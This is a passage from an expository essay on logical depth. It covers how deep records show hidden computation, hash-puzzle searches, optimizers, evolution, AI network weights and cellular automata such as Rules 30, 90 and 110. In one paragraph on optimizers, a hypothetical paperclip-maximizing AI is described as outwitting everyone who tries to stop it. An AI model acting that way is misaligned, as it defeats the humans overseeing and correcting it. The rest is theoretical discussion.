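For example, suppose an actor performs a billion steps and leaves a record that is 10^30 steps deep at a significance level of 100 bits. Even if simulating the actor on the universal computer squares its running time, that accounts for only 10^18 steps. The rest must come from the actor's contents and inputs, which together must be nearly 10^30 steps deep at a level of 50 bits, unless something with a probability of about 2^−50 happened. The record's depth therefore shows that the work was done somewhere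 in its causal past, but not necessarily by the actor.

"Fast" here means using few operations, not taking little time. A graphics chip that produces an answer in a tenth of a second may have performed trillions of operations in parallel, which an ordinary universal computer would have to perform one at a time. Such a chip might do deep work of its own even though it appears to answer at once.

Relative depth can show how much work the actor must have done itself. If the actor ran for t steps, anyone with a copy of its starting state and all its inputs can reproduce its behavior by running the copy for t steps. So the depth of the behavior relative to that starting state and those inputs can't be much greater than t, unless the actor's coin tosses came out in an unlikely way. A large relative depth therefore shows that the actor itself computed for a long time. This requires the observer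 to have a complete list of what the actor had and received. If a chess player gets messages from an engine through a hidden earpiece, the observer will leave them off the list and credit the player with the engine's work.

A device that replays a recording of an expert's moves is the extreme case of a fast actor. Its list of moves is identical to the expert's, so it has the same depth, and nobody could tell the device from the expert by studying the list. But the moves are shallow relative to the recording, since the device only copies them. The full table of responses would also distinguish the device from the expert, because if the opponent departs from the recorded game, the device still plays the next recorded move, which may not even be legal.

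Some inherited work is harder to expose. A neural network trained to imitate the results of long searches can respond sensibly to new positions in one quick pass. In the dialogue on function and purpose, Ramana Kumar and colleagues use the weights of a trained Go network as their example of something best compressed as a product of optimization. A message that gives the network's layout and training objective provides much of the information needed to reconstruct the weights, and the rest is random noise from the starting values. The network's moves are shallow given the weights, but they may be very deep given only the training recipe and the noise, because the receiver then has to repeat the training. Kumar and colleagues also point out that what an optimizer produces need not be an optimizer itself.

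One might try to measure the inherited part of the work by subtraction:

depth(y) − depth(y given x)

Roughly speaking, this difference can't exceed the depth of x, because one way to compute y is to compute x first and continue from there. *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes the same difference as a goal for an imaginary all-powerful machine, with y as a description of the universe and x as a description of humanity. Its author hoped the machine would then have to continue what humans had started. Commenters objected that the machine could instead scramble the description of humanity repeatedly with a hash function, which quickly turns data into random-looking digits. The author was not convinced, because the result might count as random and therefore shallow.

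The objection applies to behavior records even if the author was right about that scheme. At best, a large difference shows that having x saves a lot of computing, which is also true when the actor copies x without understanding it. The difference can also be negative. In the chess engine example, taking the engine as given made the moves deeper, so the subtraction doesn't divide the work neatly between the actor and its sources.

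### The fossil, the pull-tab and the bacterium

Most of Bennett's physical examples involve no actor. A fossil does nothing, but it is deep because only long evolution by natural selection could plausibly have produced it. According to *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, even a small fragment of a system that has evolved to a deep state can contain evidence of the whole system's depth, and a single DNA molecule contains evidence of a nontrivial history. By the same reasoning, an email might be deep because its language has a long history, even if the sender wrote it without thinking.

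An object can also become deep through contact with something deep. During his talk, Bennett showed a beer-can pull-tab that he had found on the ground outside the hotel. He called it a "trivial and worthless byproduct" of biological evolution, but said it was so implausible without some such evolution that it had probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer. The ground's depth came only from the tab someone had dropped there, since the ground itself had computed nothing.

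The physicist Joel Lebowitz then asked how the beer-can top compared with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada. Bennett replied that the Alhambra is deeper, "but maybe not much". Both contain evidence of the general course of biological and cultural evolution, and the palace is deeper only if it also contains evidence of processes that a civilization doesn't need in order to produce beer cans. Seth Lloyd asked whether the tab was as complex as the whole civilization. Bennett said this depended partly on the computer. A parallel computer could simulate the civilization's other plausible byproducts without taking more time, so they would add nothing to the civilization's depth. A serial computer would have to simulate them one after another, so the difference in depth between the tab and the civilization might be greater.

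Comparing actors by the depth of their behavior is difficult because, on Earth, almost any detailed record may contain traces of life and civilization, which would make it very deep before the actor has contributed anything. For example, a cleaning robot that turns whenever it hits a wall leaves a record of the building's floor plan, which is the product of architects and a long history of building. The remedy is to take the surroundings as given and ask how deep the robot's turns are relative to them. The turns should be shallow if the robot's rule is as simple as it sounds.

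Copying adds little depth. In Bennett's example of a flask of nutrient broth, the first bacterium hardly changes the flask's free energy but sharply increases its depth. Its descendants use up a lot of free energy but add very little depth, because a computer that has produced one bacterium can produce the rest by copying it. Similarly, the records of a thousand identical robots that all do the same thing are together hardly deeper than one of those records. Adding up their individual depths would count the same computation a thousand times.

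Andy Albrecht asked what happens to the complexity of the flask when the bacteria die. Bennett answered that the flask is probably still pretty deep immediately afterwards, but becomes shallow again once everything has decayed to an equilibrium mixture of carbon dioxide, water and so on. He guessed that not much depth is ever destroyed in the universe as a whole, because deep objects contaminate their surroundings. An observer who has only the flask, however, cannot examine those surroundings.

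### Two coordinated actors

An observer who has only part of a record can also miss its depth, as in the earlier example of two shallow strings that are deep together. That example combined a deep string x with a series of coin tosses r using "exclusive or", which writes a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they match. If x begins 0110 and r begins 1010, the result begins 1100. Combining the result with r in the same way gives back 0110.

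Suppose that one actor performs r, turning left for 0 and right for 1, and a second actor performs the combined string in the same way. To an observer who sees only the second actor, the turns look like coin tosses. Each possible string of turns is equally likely whatever x is, so the second actor's record alone contains no evidence about x, even for someone with unlimited computing power. The same is true of the first actor's record. Only an observer with both records can recover x and find that the pair is deep.

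Even then, the records don't show which actor knew x. The combined string is just as random as r, and combining it with x gives r, so the two actors could have swapped roles without changing the probability of any pair of records. Perhaps neither did any work, and someone else computed x and gave each of them one of the two strings.

A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, describes the same situation with two spies. Alice encrypts a deep message with a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. The encrypted message is deep for her own side, which has the pad, but shallow for Bob, who is on the other side and doesn't. Because the message is shallow by itself and deep relative to the pad, it refutes a suggestion in the same thread that, roughly, a string is always deeper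 by itself than relative to other data.

Hiding depth completely in this way requires the actors to share as many random bits as there are in the record. Suppose they share only a 128-bit key and replace r with the output of a stream cipher. The second actor's record then has a short description, which is to compute x, run the cipher and combine the two. If x is deep, the record is deep too, at a significance level at most about 128 bits lower. A single actor's behavior now contains evidence of a long computation, but the record is also cryptic, and the observer may have to break the cipher to find that evidence.

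## When optimizers leave deep behavior and when they do not

In their dialogue on function and purpose, Ramana Kumar, John Wentworth and Steve Petersen discussed how to recognize the product of an optimizer. Wentworth suggested looking at the shortest program for the data. If this program has the form "find the x that maximizes this objective under these constraints", and programs of any other form are much longer, then he said optimization for that objective is a good model of the data.

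Petersen had imagined spending decades collecting pieces of driftwood that fit together into a sphere with almost no gaps. A plain list of the shapes would be very long. A program could save many bits by listing some of the pieces and computing the others as the shapes that best fill the gaps. Wentworth added that these savings shrink as someone scatters the pile. They also depend on the observer, because the objective only has to be short in terms that the observer already knows. (Petersen objected that the laws of physics compress an ordinary rock as well.)

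The criterion concerns only the length of programs. Depth also requires them to be slow, and programs that maximize something often are.

### Short programs for long searches

A maximizing program needs only about log n bits to specify that its candidates are n-bit strings, but it may have to score all 2^n of them. Going from 100-bit to 200-bit candidates therefore adds almost nothing to the program's length but multiplies the work by 2^100, or about 10^30.

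Even so, an output isn't deep just because its shortest program is slow, since a slightly longer program may be fast. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* suggests that the shortest sorting program is probably bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. For 20 items, this takes about 2.4 × 10^18 shuffles on average. Merge sort, which sorts short stretches of the list and then combines them, needs at most 69 comparisons. Its program might be a few hundred bits longer, but that is small compared with the roughly 8,500 bits needed to specify an ordering of 1,000 items. A long sorted list is therefore shallow relative to the unsorted one, even if it was sorted by bogosort.

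Bennett's example of a search without such a shortcut is finding a preimage of a random function. Suppose coin tosses have assigned an n-bit output to every n-bit input. A preimage of the all-zero output is an input that the function turns into n zeros. Someone who knows nothing about the function except the outputs they look up can only try inputs one at a time. Each input has a 2^−n chance of being a preimage, so the search takes about 2^n lookups. For large n, there is a 37% chance that no preimage exists. "Print the first preimage" is a very short instruction, so the preimage is deep relative to the function. A program that contains k bits of the preimage needs only about 2^(n−k) lookups, but those k bits are redundant because the search would have found them anyway.

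The largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1 is an example that doesn't need a random function. It fits Wentworth's form exactly, since the objective is size and the constraints are that the number is prime and divides 2^136 + 1. Semenov and colleagues trace this example to Adleman's *Time, Space and Randomness* (1979). The number 2^136 + 1 itself also has a short description but is quick to compute, while a random number of similar size has no short description.

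The factor is 373,200,722,470,799,764,577. Finding it was hard work in 1979, but a home computer can now do it in seconds, because modern factoring methods don't try possible divisors one after another. So the factor was never as deep as it looked, and at 69 bits it is also far too short for a reliable measurement of depth. Better methods also made it feasible to factor a much larger number, 2^251 − 1. By one estimate, traditional search on conventional machines would have taken about 10^20 years, but mathematicians finished factoring it in 1984 with a new method called the quadratic sieve.

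### A thousand puzzles

Hash functions give a better example. One widely used hash function, SHA-256, turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Suppose a solver gets 1,000 puzzles, numbered from 1 to 1,000. For each one, it must find the smallest whole number that, hashed together with the puzzle's number, gives a result starting with 40 zero bits. Bitcoin miners solve similar puzzles, though they don't have to find the smallest answer.

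Each candidate has a one in 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) chance of passing the test, so the solver needs about 1.1 × 10^12 hash evaluations per puzzle and about 1.1 × 10^15 for all of them. An answer is typically about 40 bits long, so the full list fills about 40,000 bits. The search program is little more than the hash function and a loop, which might take a few thousand bits. A program that prints the answers from a stored list would therefore have more than 30,000 redundant bits.

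Other programs fall between these two because they contain part of each answer. For example, a program that contains the last ten bits of every answer only has to test candidates that end in those bits. This adds 10,000 bits to the program and divides the work by 1,024.

| Bits of each answer in the program | Bits added to the program | Hash evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
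| 20 | 20,000 | 1.0 × 10^9 |
| 30 | 30,000 | 1.0 × 10^6 |
| All | about 40,000 | 0 |

The depth of the list is about 10^12 hash evaluations at a significance level of 10,000 bits and close to 10^15 at much lower levels. With 1,000 redundant bits, the program can reduce the work by only half if it stores one bit of every answer, and by only 2.5% if it stores 25 complete answers.

*From Grind to Grasp* works out the same trade-off for a single search. If a test accepts exactly one n-bit string and the program already has the first k bits, 2^(n−k) candidates remain. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, saw something similar when they trained a language model to predict the result of applying a simple rule four times to a row of 32 cells, with some of the starting cells hidden. Training compute grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect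 if the model learned to try every combination of their values.

Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, proves a more general result about searches for a program that reproduces a given sequence. The result covers methods that learn about a candidate only from its score, such as simulated annealing and evolutionary algorithms. Under certain conditions, each bit of knowledge about the problem's structure built into such a search can at most halve the number of candidates left to score. Silva calls this limit on replacing search with knowledge a conservation law.

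All this assumes that there is no way to find the answers much faster than by trying candidates in turn. There is good evidence for this but no proof. Published attacks that work backwards from an output of SHA-256 to an input reach only 45 of its 64 steps. But if someone discovered a way to solve each puzzle with a thousand evaluations, that would show that the depth of the list had always been at most about a million evaluations. A general proof is probably a long way off. Since anyone can check a candidate quickly, proving that an endless family of ever larger puzzles of this kind has no efficient solution would also prove that P differs from NP, a famous open problem in mathematics.

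### Measuring goals without measuring time

The essay *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a way to measure how goal-directed an agent is. It starts with the length of the shortest program for the agent's behavior, where "behavior" means the rule that turns everything the agent has observed into its next action. From this it subtracts the length of the simplest utility function (a rule that scores whole histories) for which the behavior is optimal. It also subtracts a specification cost, the number of bits needed to single out the behavior from all the others that are equally optimal:

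telos = behavior complexity − utility function complexity − specification cost

This leaves out a constant for converting one kind of description into the other.

Without the specification cost, a function that scores every history as 0 would explain any behavior, because every behavior maximizes it. With that cost included, the function saves nothing, since one still has to describe the whole behavior. Inventing a function that rewards an agent for doing whatever its program makes it do doesn't help either. Such a function always exists, but it has to contain the program, so the telos is close to zero.

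The essay contrasts a pocket calculator with an imaginary AI that maximizes the number of paperclips. The calculator's telos is very low because its "goal", to display the right result for whatever someone types, is as complex as its behavior. According to the essay, the paperclip maximizer has an enormous telos because it responds to every obstacle in a complex way but pursues a goal that can be written in a few lines. Humans fall in between, since no simple function fits their behavior much better than a list of evolved habits.

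But the measure ignores running time, which is a problem for the paperclip example. If a program can find the best action by trying all possible plans, then "do whatever leads to the most paperclips" is itself a short program for the maximizer's behavior. The behavior is then hardly more complex than the goal, so the telos is small. This doesn't happen in the essay only because it defines an optimal action using Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out. With any prediction method a computer can run, over a limited number of future steps, the difference in complexity mostly disappears.

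The puzzle solver has almost no telos, even though it does nothing but pursue a goal. Its goal takes a few thousand bits to describe, but so does its behavior, because the search program produces all the answers. If programs for the behavior have to finish within a million steps, the search takes too long, so the shortest program has to contain most of the 40,000 bits of answers, and the telos rises to tens of thousands of bits. Telos with this time limit is nearly the same as computational depth, which subtracts a string's complexity without a time limit from its complexity with one. So a sensible version of the telos margin may need something very close to depth.

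### The conditions for depth

An optimizer leaves a deep record if its objective is short, its search takes a lot of computation, the objective determines enough of the answer, and no shortcut leads to the same output. The puzzles meet all four conditions if the hash function is as good as it seems, but many searches don't.

Suppose a robot opens 1,000 locks, each set by the manufacturer to a random 40-bit combination, by trying one combination after another. It needs about 5.5 × 10^14 tries, half as many as the puzzle solver. But the list of combinations it writes down is shallow, because it is a random string. The robot's effort went into copying random bits from the locks onto the list. The objective "open these locks" is long when written as a program, because the program must contain the combinations to specify which locks are meant.

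A search can also take too little computation to leave deep behavior. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* mentions randomized mazes as a setting where a trained system might have to search, since there are few regularities to exploit. But finding the shortest way out of an ordinary maze only requires visiting each square about once, so the route is shallow relative to the map. Searches that require a lot of computation tend to come from problems where the number of candidates grows exponentially and a near miss doesn't help locate the right answer.

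Each puzzle has exactly one right answer because the answer must be the smallest number that passes. Without such a rule, a solver has to choose among equally good answers, and a program that outputs the record must specify those choices. Suppose any 100-bit number whose hash starts with 40 zeros counts as an answer. About 2^60 numbers pass, so a solver that starts from a random place returns an answer with about 60 random bits. The program has to contain these bits, but it can still find the other 40 by searching. The list therefore becomes longer but stays about as deep.

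A lax objective does limit the evidence. If one candidate in 2^b passes, using the objective to describe an answer saves at most about b bits, so a program that prints the answer has at most about b redundant bits. Yudkowsky's formula for optimization power gives the same number, b. Optimization power therefore roughly limits the significance of the depth that a search produces, while the search's running time limits the depth itself. For example, a solver that accepts half of all candidates can provide only about one bit of evidence per answer, however long it takes to test each candidate.

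A mathematical proof must pass a strict test, but there are many ways to prove the same theorem and countless ways to write down each proof. According to *From Grind to Grasp*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had proved in 88 hours that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens of text along the way. A very short program could go through all possible texts in alphabetical order and print the first valid proof of the theorem, but this would almost certainly be a different proof from the agents'. A program that prints the agents' proof needs bits to specify their choices. Even so, only a tiny fraction of texts of that length are valid proofs, so plenty of redundancy may remain. Whether the proof is deep then depends on whether there is a much quicker way to produce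 it.

The absence of shortcuts is the hardest condition to check, because a search may not reveal a shortcut that exists. Silva describes problems in which a program contains a hidden binary number and every wrong guess scores zero. With 40 hidden digits, any method that uses only the scores needs about 550 billion guesses on average. But anyone can calculate the hidden digits from the first number in the target sequence, with a few arithmetic operations per digit. A solver that relied on the scores would therefore do an enormous amount of computation and still leave a shallow record.

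### Natural selection

Bennett had evolution in mind from the beginning. According to Semenov and colleagues, Chaitin's 1977 paper quoted Bennett's thesis that the most probable explanation for the sequence of bases in natural DNA is "an extremely long evolutionary process". The thesis is about the length of that process, but selection is an important part of it, so we can ask how well selection meets the conditions for depth.

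Natural selection's objective looks short, since genes spread if they help make more copies of themselves. But which genes do so depends on the climate, predators and other organisms, and much of this is due to chance. The genetic record also contains many frozen accidents, chance events that later generations inherited and built on. One possible example is that living things make their proteins from left-handed amino acids, although the mirror-image versions might have worked just as well. A program that prints a real genome has to include such accidents.

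In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett imagines an Earth where a deterministic pseudorandom generator makes every choice that chance made on ours. Its organisms would be different from ours but just as intricate. A program for one of their genomes would need to contain only the laws of nature, the starting conditions, the generator and directions for finding the genome, so the genome would have very little Kolmogorov complexity. Yet Bennett argues that it would be about as deep as a genome on our Earth, because the program would still have to simulate the history that produced it. A burst of radiation can instantly add random letters to a genome, which makes it more complex but hardly any deeper. On this view, frozen accidents account for most of a genome's complexity and very little of its depth.

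A program could skip part of the history by listing the mutations that selection favored, much as it could store bits of the puzzle answers. The program then doesn't have to simulate all the variants that failed, but the list is redundant if the simulation would have identified those mutations anyway. Mutations that don't affect survival are not redundant in this way. Like random errors in a message, they gradually lower the significance of whatever depth the genome has. Selection counteracts this in the parts of the genome that affect survival, because organisms with harmful errors leave fewer descendants.

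It is less clear how much of the depth comes from selection's search through alternatives. That depends partly on whether incomplete solutions are useful, as another of Silva's results illustrates. Suppose an organism has to get 40 two-way choices right. If each correct choice improves the score by itself, the best possible strategy needs 21 trials on average. If the score improves only when a whole block of ten is correct, the best strategy needs about 2,000 trials, and if it improves only when all 40 choices are correct, about 550 billion. Silva notes that this score is essentially the one van Nimwegen and Crutchfield used in their theory of evolutionary search.

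Natural selection is much clumsier than the best possible strategy, but it too depends on partial successes. It couldn't accumulate 40 changes that are useless until the last one arrives. So we can learn little about depth from the number of possible genomes. An evolved genome may be deep mainly because of how variants have to be tested. For each variant, a program has to simulate an organism that grows up, competes and reproduces in a changing environment. It also has to test the variants in order, because each generation starts from the survivors of the one before. Much of this work would also be needed to simulate a planet without selection among variants, so it is hard to attribute the depth to selection alone.

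The training of AI systems is easier to analyze because we know the whole procedure. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play chess at a superhuman level without any human games to learn from. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, but thousands of hours of training on specialized chips produced a neural network with megabytes of weights. They point out that the network has nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity as the rules and algorithm together, although anyone with limited computing power would much rather have the network.

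If a pseudorandom generator with a short seed supplied all the randomness in training, then a short program can reproduce the weights exactly, and a program that prints them has tens of millions of redundant bits. That allows far more significance than the thousand puzzles do. Again, there is no proof that a shortcut doesn't exist. Somebody may yet find a much faster way to train an equally strong network, but that wouldn't make these particular weights shallow unless the faster method reproduced most of them. The exact weights may therefore be deep even if good chess is not, but their depth would come largely from details of the training run that have little to do with how well the network plays.

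### Optimizers that leave shallow records

A thermostat compares the room's temperature with its setting and switches the heater on or off. It counts as an optimizer because it keeps steering the room back to the same temperature, even if someone opens a window, but it never compares alternatives. A year-long record of whether the heater is on, at one bit per minute, is 525,600 bits long, and a program given the temperature readings can reproduce it with one comparison per minute. The record is therefore shallow relative to the temperatures. If it is deep by itself, the depth must have come from the weather or the people in the house. Thermostats clearly steer toward a goal without producing depth, and many more elaborate control systems probably do too.

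Even when restricted to optimizers that search, the claim fails because some of them produce very tidy results. Suppose the paperclip maximizer plans for years, outwits everyone who tries to stop it, and finally covers the planet with identical paperclips in straight rows. A record of the final state would be almost as repetitive as a string of zeros. The plan and a record of the machine's actions might both be deep, but the paperclips have replaced nearly all the evidence. The same happens on a small scale when a janitor cleans a blackboard full of calculations. An optimizer can destroy depth as easily as produce it, so the claim can only apply to records that preserve the hard part of the work.

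In other cases there is no hard part, because a formula gives the best answer. One example, from the discussion below *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, is Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations. With 1,000 equations and 1,000 unknowns, it takes roughly a billion arithmetic operations. If each unknown is a 64-bit number, there are 2^64,000 possible solutions, but the method never tries any of them. If an engineer who has never heard of the method finds the solution by years of trial and error, the answer is the same string as the formula's, so it is exactly as shallow. How hard an optimizer worked is therefore a poor guide to the depth of what it produced.

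This also means that progress in optimization tends to reduce the depth we can credibly claim for old records. One participant in the same discussion says that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a suboptimal action. Another points out that people working on difficult problems spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies and test few complete solutions. Whenever such methods turn into a fast general algorithm, we judge every answer previously found by brute force to be shallow, as happened with the prime factor of 2^136 + 1.

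Finally, some optimizers do best by acting at random. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each option at random with equal probability can't lose on average against any opponent. Over 1,000 rounds, this player's choices contain about 1,585 random bits and no depth. A player whose choices followed a pattern would do worse, at least against opponents who could spot it.

Poker is less extreme, because working out how often to bluff can take a lot of computing. But the player still decides at random each time whether to bluff, and an observer sees only those decisions. After a million decisions in identical situations, the observer could estimate the bluffing frequency to within about a tenth of a percentage point. That gives about ten bits of information about the player's calculations, mixed in with up to a million random bits.

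## Deep outputs from iterated functions and cellular automata

The hash puzzles take a lot of computing because the solver has to find numbers that pass a test, but a computation can be just as long without any test. Bennett's 1988 chapter gives an example that starts with a string of zeros and repeatedly applies a random-looking function for a fixed number of rounds. The process has no goal, since nothing scores or compares the strings along the way. Yet its output is probably about as deep as that of any computation of the same length.

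### A trillion rounds

Bennett showed that repeatedly applying a random function with n-bit inputs and outputs, like the one in the preimage search, to a string of n zeros produces a string whose depth relative to the function is proportional to the time actually used. The function's value at an input nobody has looked up is as unpredictable as a series of coin tosses, so someone who doesn't know the string after 99 rounds knows nothing about the string after 100. The rounds therefore have to be computed one after another.

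The number of rounds can't be too large, because the process eventually returns to an earlier string and then repeats the same loop. With n-bit strings, this usually happens after about 2^(n/2) rounds, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. For 40-bit strings that is about a million rounds, so a program could skip most of a trillion rounds by finding the loop and working out where in it the process would stop. For 40,000-bit strings, the loop usually takes about 10^6,020 rounds to appear.

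A real machine can't store a table of coin tosses for every 40,000-bit input, so a short program has to compute the function. The proof then no longer applies, because the program may have structure that makes it possible to skip rounds. Bennett's argument for real computations therefore needs the unproved assumption that strong pseudorandom functions exist.

For example, we can build a function from SHA-256. Each round computes 157 hashes of the current 40,000-bit string, with the number 1 in front of the string for the first hash, 2 for the second, and so on. It then joins the hashes in order and drops the last 192 bits to get the next 40,000-bit string. The program runs 10^12 rounds. It contains only the hash function, a loop and the number of rounds, so we assume it has 3,000 bits.

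A program that prints the final string is about 40,000 bits long, and about 37,000 of those bits are redundant. A program could instead store the string from halfway through and compute the remaining half a trillion rounds. But it would have to contain the hash function as well as the 40,000 stored bits, so it would be even more redundant than the print program and much slower. Storing only part of the halfway string doesn't help, because one wrong bit leads to a completely different result and the program has no test for which values of the missing bits are correct.

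If there is no shortcut through the hash function, the depth is therefore close to a trillion rounds at a significance level of 100 bits, 10,000 bits or 35,000 bits. It drops only near 37,000 bits, which is the length of the output minus the length of the program, and then it falls at once to the time needed to copy out the string. (The puzzle answers lose their depth more gradually.)

Small details of the function can make its output shallow. SHA-256 processes its input in blocks of 512 bits and carries forward only a 256-bit summary of the blocks so far. If the numbers from 1 to 157 came after the string instead of before it, all 157 hashes would share the same summary of the first 39,936 bits. A program could store that summary from the last round and the remaining 64 bits of the string, then compute the output immediately. The output would look just as random, but it would be shallow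 at any significance level above about 320 bits.

Engineers designed SHA-256 for a purpose, but the depth at 35,000 bits of significance must come from running the program, not from their design work. A 3,000-bit program can't have great depth at more than about 3,000 bits of significance, however long its designers worked on it. No one needs to pick a particular function either, since almost any choice of key should do if strong pseudorandom functions exist.

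### How cellular automata work

Bennett's example uses a function that scrambles its input thoroughly. Cellular automata are much simpler, and some of them may also produce depth.

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each with the value 0 or 1, that all update at the same time. A cell's next value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbors. These three values can occur in eight combinations, so a rule lists eight outputs, one for each combination, and there are 2^8 = 256 rules. A rule's number is its eight outputs read as a binary number. The physicist Stephen Wolfram began studying these rules systematically in the early 1980s.

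| Left, center, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from a single 1 in an endless row of zeros, Rule 30 produces 111, then 11001, then 1101111. The middle 0 in 11001 comes from the 111 in the row before. The pattern grows by at most one cell on each side per step, so row n has at most 2n + 1 cells. Computing every row up to row n therefore takes about n² updates, or about a trillion for row 1,000,000.

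### Rule 90 has a shortcut

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbors is 1. Starting from a single 1, this produces a pattern of nested triangles that has a simple formula. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (Nersissian, 2026) shows that every second cell of a row comes from a row of Pascal's triangle, with 1 for an odd number and 0 for an even one, and that the cells between are 0. For example, the fifth step corresponds to 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, which gives 10100000101.

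Entry k of row t in Pascal's triangle is odd exactly when every binary digit that is 1 in k is also 1 in t. We can therefore tell whether an entry in row 1,000,000 is odd by comparing two 20-digit binary numbers, without computing the entry itself, which may be huge.

Rule 90 has a shortcut for other starting rows too. If the number of steps is a power of two, such as 64, a cell is 1 after 64 steps exactly when only one of the two cells 64 places to its left and right was 1 at the start. Since 1,000,000 is the sum of seven powers of two, seven such jumps replace a million steps. Rule 90 therefore can't add much depth to any starting row, no matter how long it runs.

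### Rule 110 and the hardest inputs

Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later proved that predicting the value of a given cell in Rule 110 after a given number of steps from a given starting row is P-complete. *Causal Depth as an Invariant of Irreducible Computation* explains that if many processors working in parallel could always solve this problem in time that grows only like a power of the logarithm of its size, then every problem in P would allow the same enormous speed-up, which most experts doubt.

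Neither theorem implies that Rule 110 produces a deep row from a given simple start. Both concern only some inputs, and the row may be easy to predict for others. A row of zeros, for example, never changes. Cook's proof uses elaborate repeating patterns as a background, and as Nersissian points out, a single 1 among zeros is a different starting condition. Bennett rejected universality as a measure of complexity for a similar reason, since it does not distinguish a system that is merely capable of complex behavior from one in which that behavior has occurred.

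Another limitation of P-completeness is that it is only indirect evidence of depth. It concerns how well work can be divided among parallel processors, whereas depth requires a lot of computation in total. An ordinary computer can solve some P-complete problems in little more time than it takes to read the input.

Universality shows that some simple starting patterns lead to deep rows, if we accept the assumption about pseudorandom functions. Some starting pattern with a short description makes Rule 110 carry out Bennett's trillion rounds. If a fast program can read the final string off the row, the slow growth law implies that the row is deep as well. But someone has to choose that starting pattern for the purpose, and the argument doesn't establish whether a single 1 also leads to deep rows.

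### Rule 30

Nobody has found a shortcut for Rule 30 that works across the whole pattern. Its center column, the values of the starting cell over time, begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and passes standard tests of randomness. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, Mathematica used the rule for many years to generate random integers.

In 2019 Wolfram offered prizes for answers to several questions about this column, including whether it ever starts to repeat. If it did, anyone could find the value of a distant cell by dividing the row number by the period and looking up the remainder. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) rules out the simplest case by proving that no column ever settles on a single value if the starting row contains a finite, nonzero number of 1s. Keeping a column constant forever would require infinitely many 1s to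 its left. If all the 1s at the start lie within w cells of the center, where w is at least 1, the center keeps its first value for at most w + 2 rows. In Rule 90, by contrast, if the starting row has a 1 on each side of the center, the center stays 0 forever because its neighbors always match.

Condrey's proof doesn't cover columns that repeat in any other way, such as alternating between 0 and 1. Even a proof that the center column never repeats would not establish depth. For example, the sequence that records whether each whole number has an even or odd number of 1s in binary never repeats, but one can compute any term almost instantly.

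There are shortcuts near the edges of the pattern. Nersissian's *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) studies diagonals, the lines of cells at a fixed distance from the right-hand edge. Each diagonal repeats. For example, the cells seven places in from the edge repeat every 32 rows, so you can find the one in row 1,000,000,000 from the remainder after dividing the row number by 32. But the periods increase without limit as you move inward.

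Nersissian also gives formulas for the diagonals, which can be used to compute a cell without computing the rows above it. These formulas have to be derived first, and before any compression they soon become long. If the edge counts as the first diagonal, the formula for the 20th has 105 terms, the one for the 36th has 3,979 and the one for the 44th has 64,939. The center column crosses a new diagonal in every row, so each formula gives only one of the column's cells. Still, these lengths don't prove that the center column is hard to compute, because at most n + 1 of the terms matter for its cell in row n. Another of Wolfram's prize questions is whether finding that cell takes at least on the order of n steps. The direct method takes on the order of n² steps, and the new results neither provide a much faster method nor rule one out.

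The starting row also matters. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that if coin tosses determine every starting cell, Rule 30's center cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at every later time. Any stretch of a later row is then as random as the coin tosses, and therefore shallow, however long the rule has been running.

### Computational irreducibility

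Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if the only way to find its state after n steps is to go through all n steps, and he conjectured that most systems without obviously simple behavior are like this. Taken literally, the definition is too strict, because a program could compute a slightly altered version of each state and correct the alteration at the end. Such a program would never compute the system's actual intermediate states, but it wouldn't be a shortcut either.

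Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye address this problem in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. They call a cellular automaton irreducible if every program that can compute row n for any n must produce, for each earlier row in turn, data from which a fixed second program can quickly recover that row. "Quickly" means in much less time than the automaton's most efficient simulation takes per row on average.

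They prove that no program can then be faster than the most efficient simulation by more than a constant factor. Any program that computes row n can be paused whenever it produces the data for an earlier row, so that the second program can write out that row. This gives a complete step-by-step simulation, and the pauses add almost nothing to the running time. If the original program were much faster than the most efficient simulation, this simulation would be too, which is impossible.

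Zwirn and Delahaye list Rules 30 and 110 among their candidates for irreducibility but do not prove that any candidate qualifies. At least one candidate, the decimal digits of 2^n, does not. Repeated squaring reaches 2^1,000,000 in 19 squarings and 6 doublings, which with fast multiplication is far quicker than doubling a million times.

Irreducibility concerns a single program that must work for every n, whereas depth concerns one string, and any program that prints that string counts, even if it prints nothing else. Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducibility by the depth of the rows and decided against it. A process whose output is always a single 0 or 1 could be irreducible, although no single bit is deep. Conversely, if a method reduces a computation from 10^18 steps to 10^12, the system isn't irreducible, but its output may still be a trillion steps deep.

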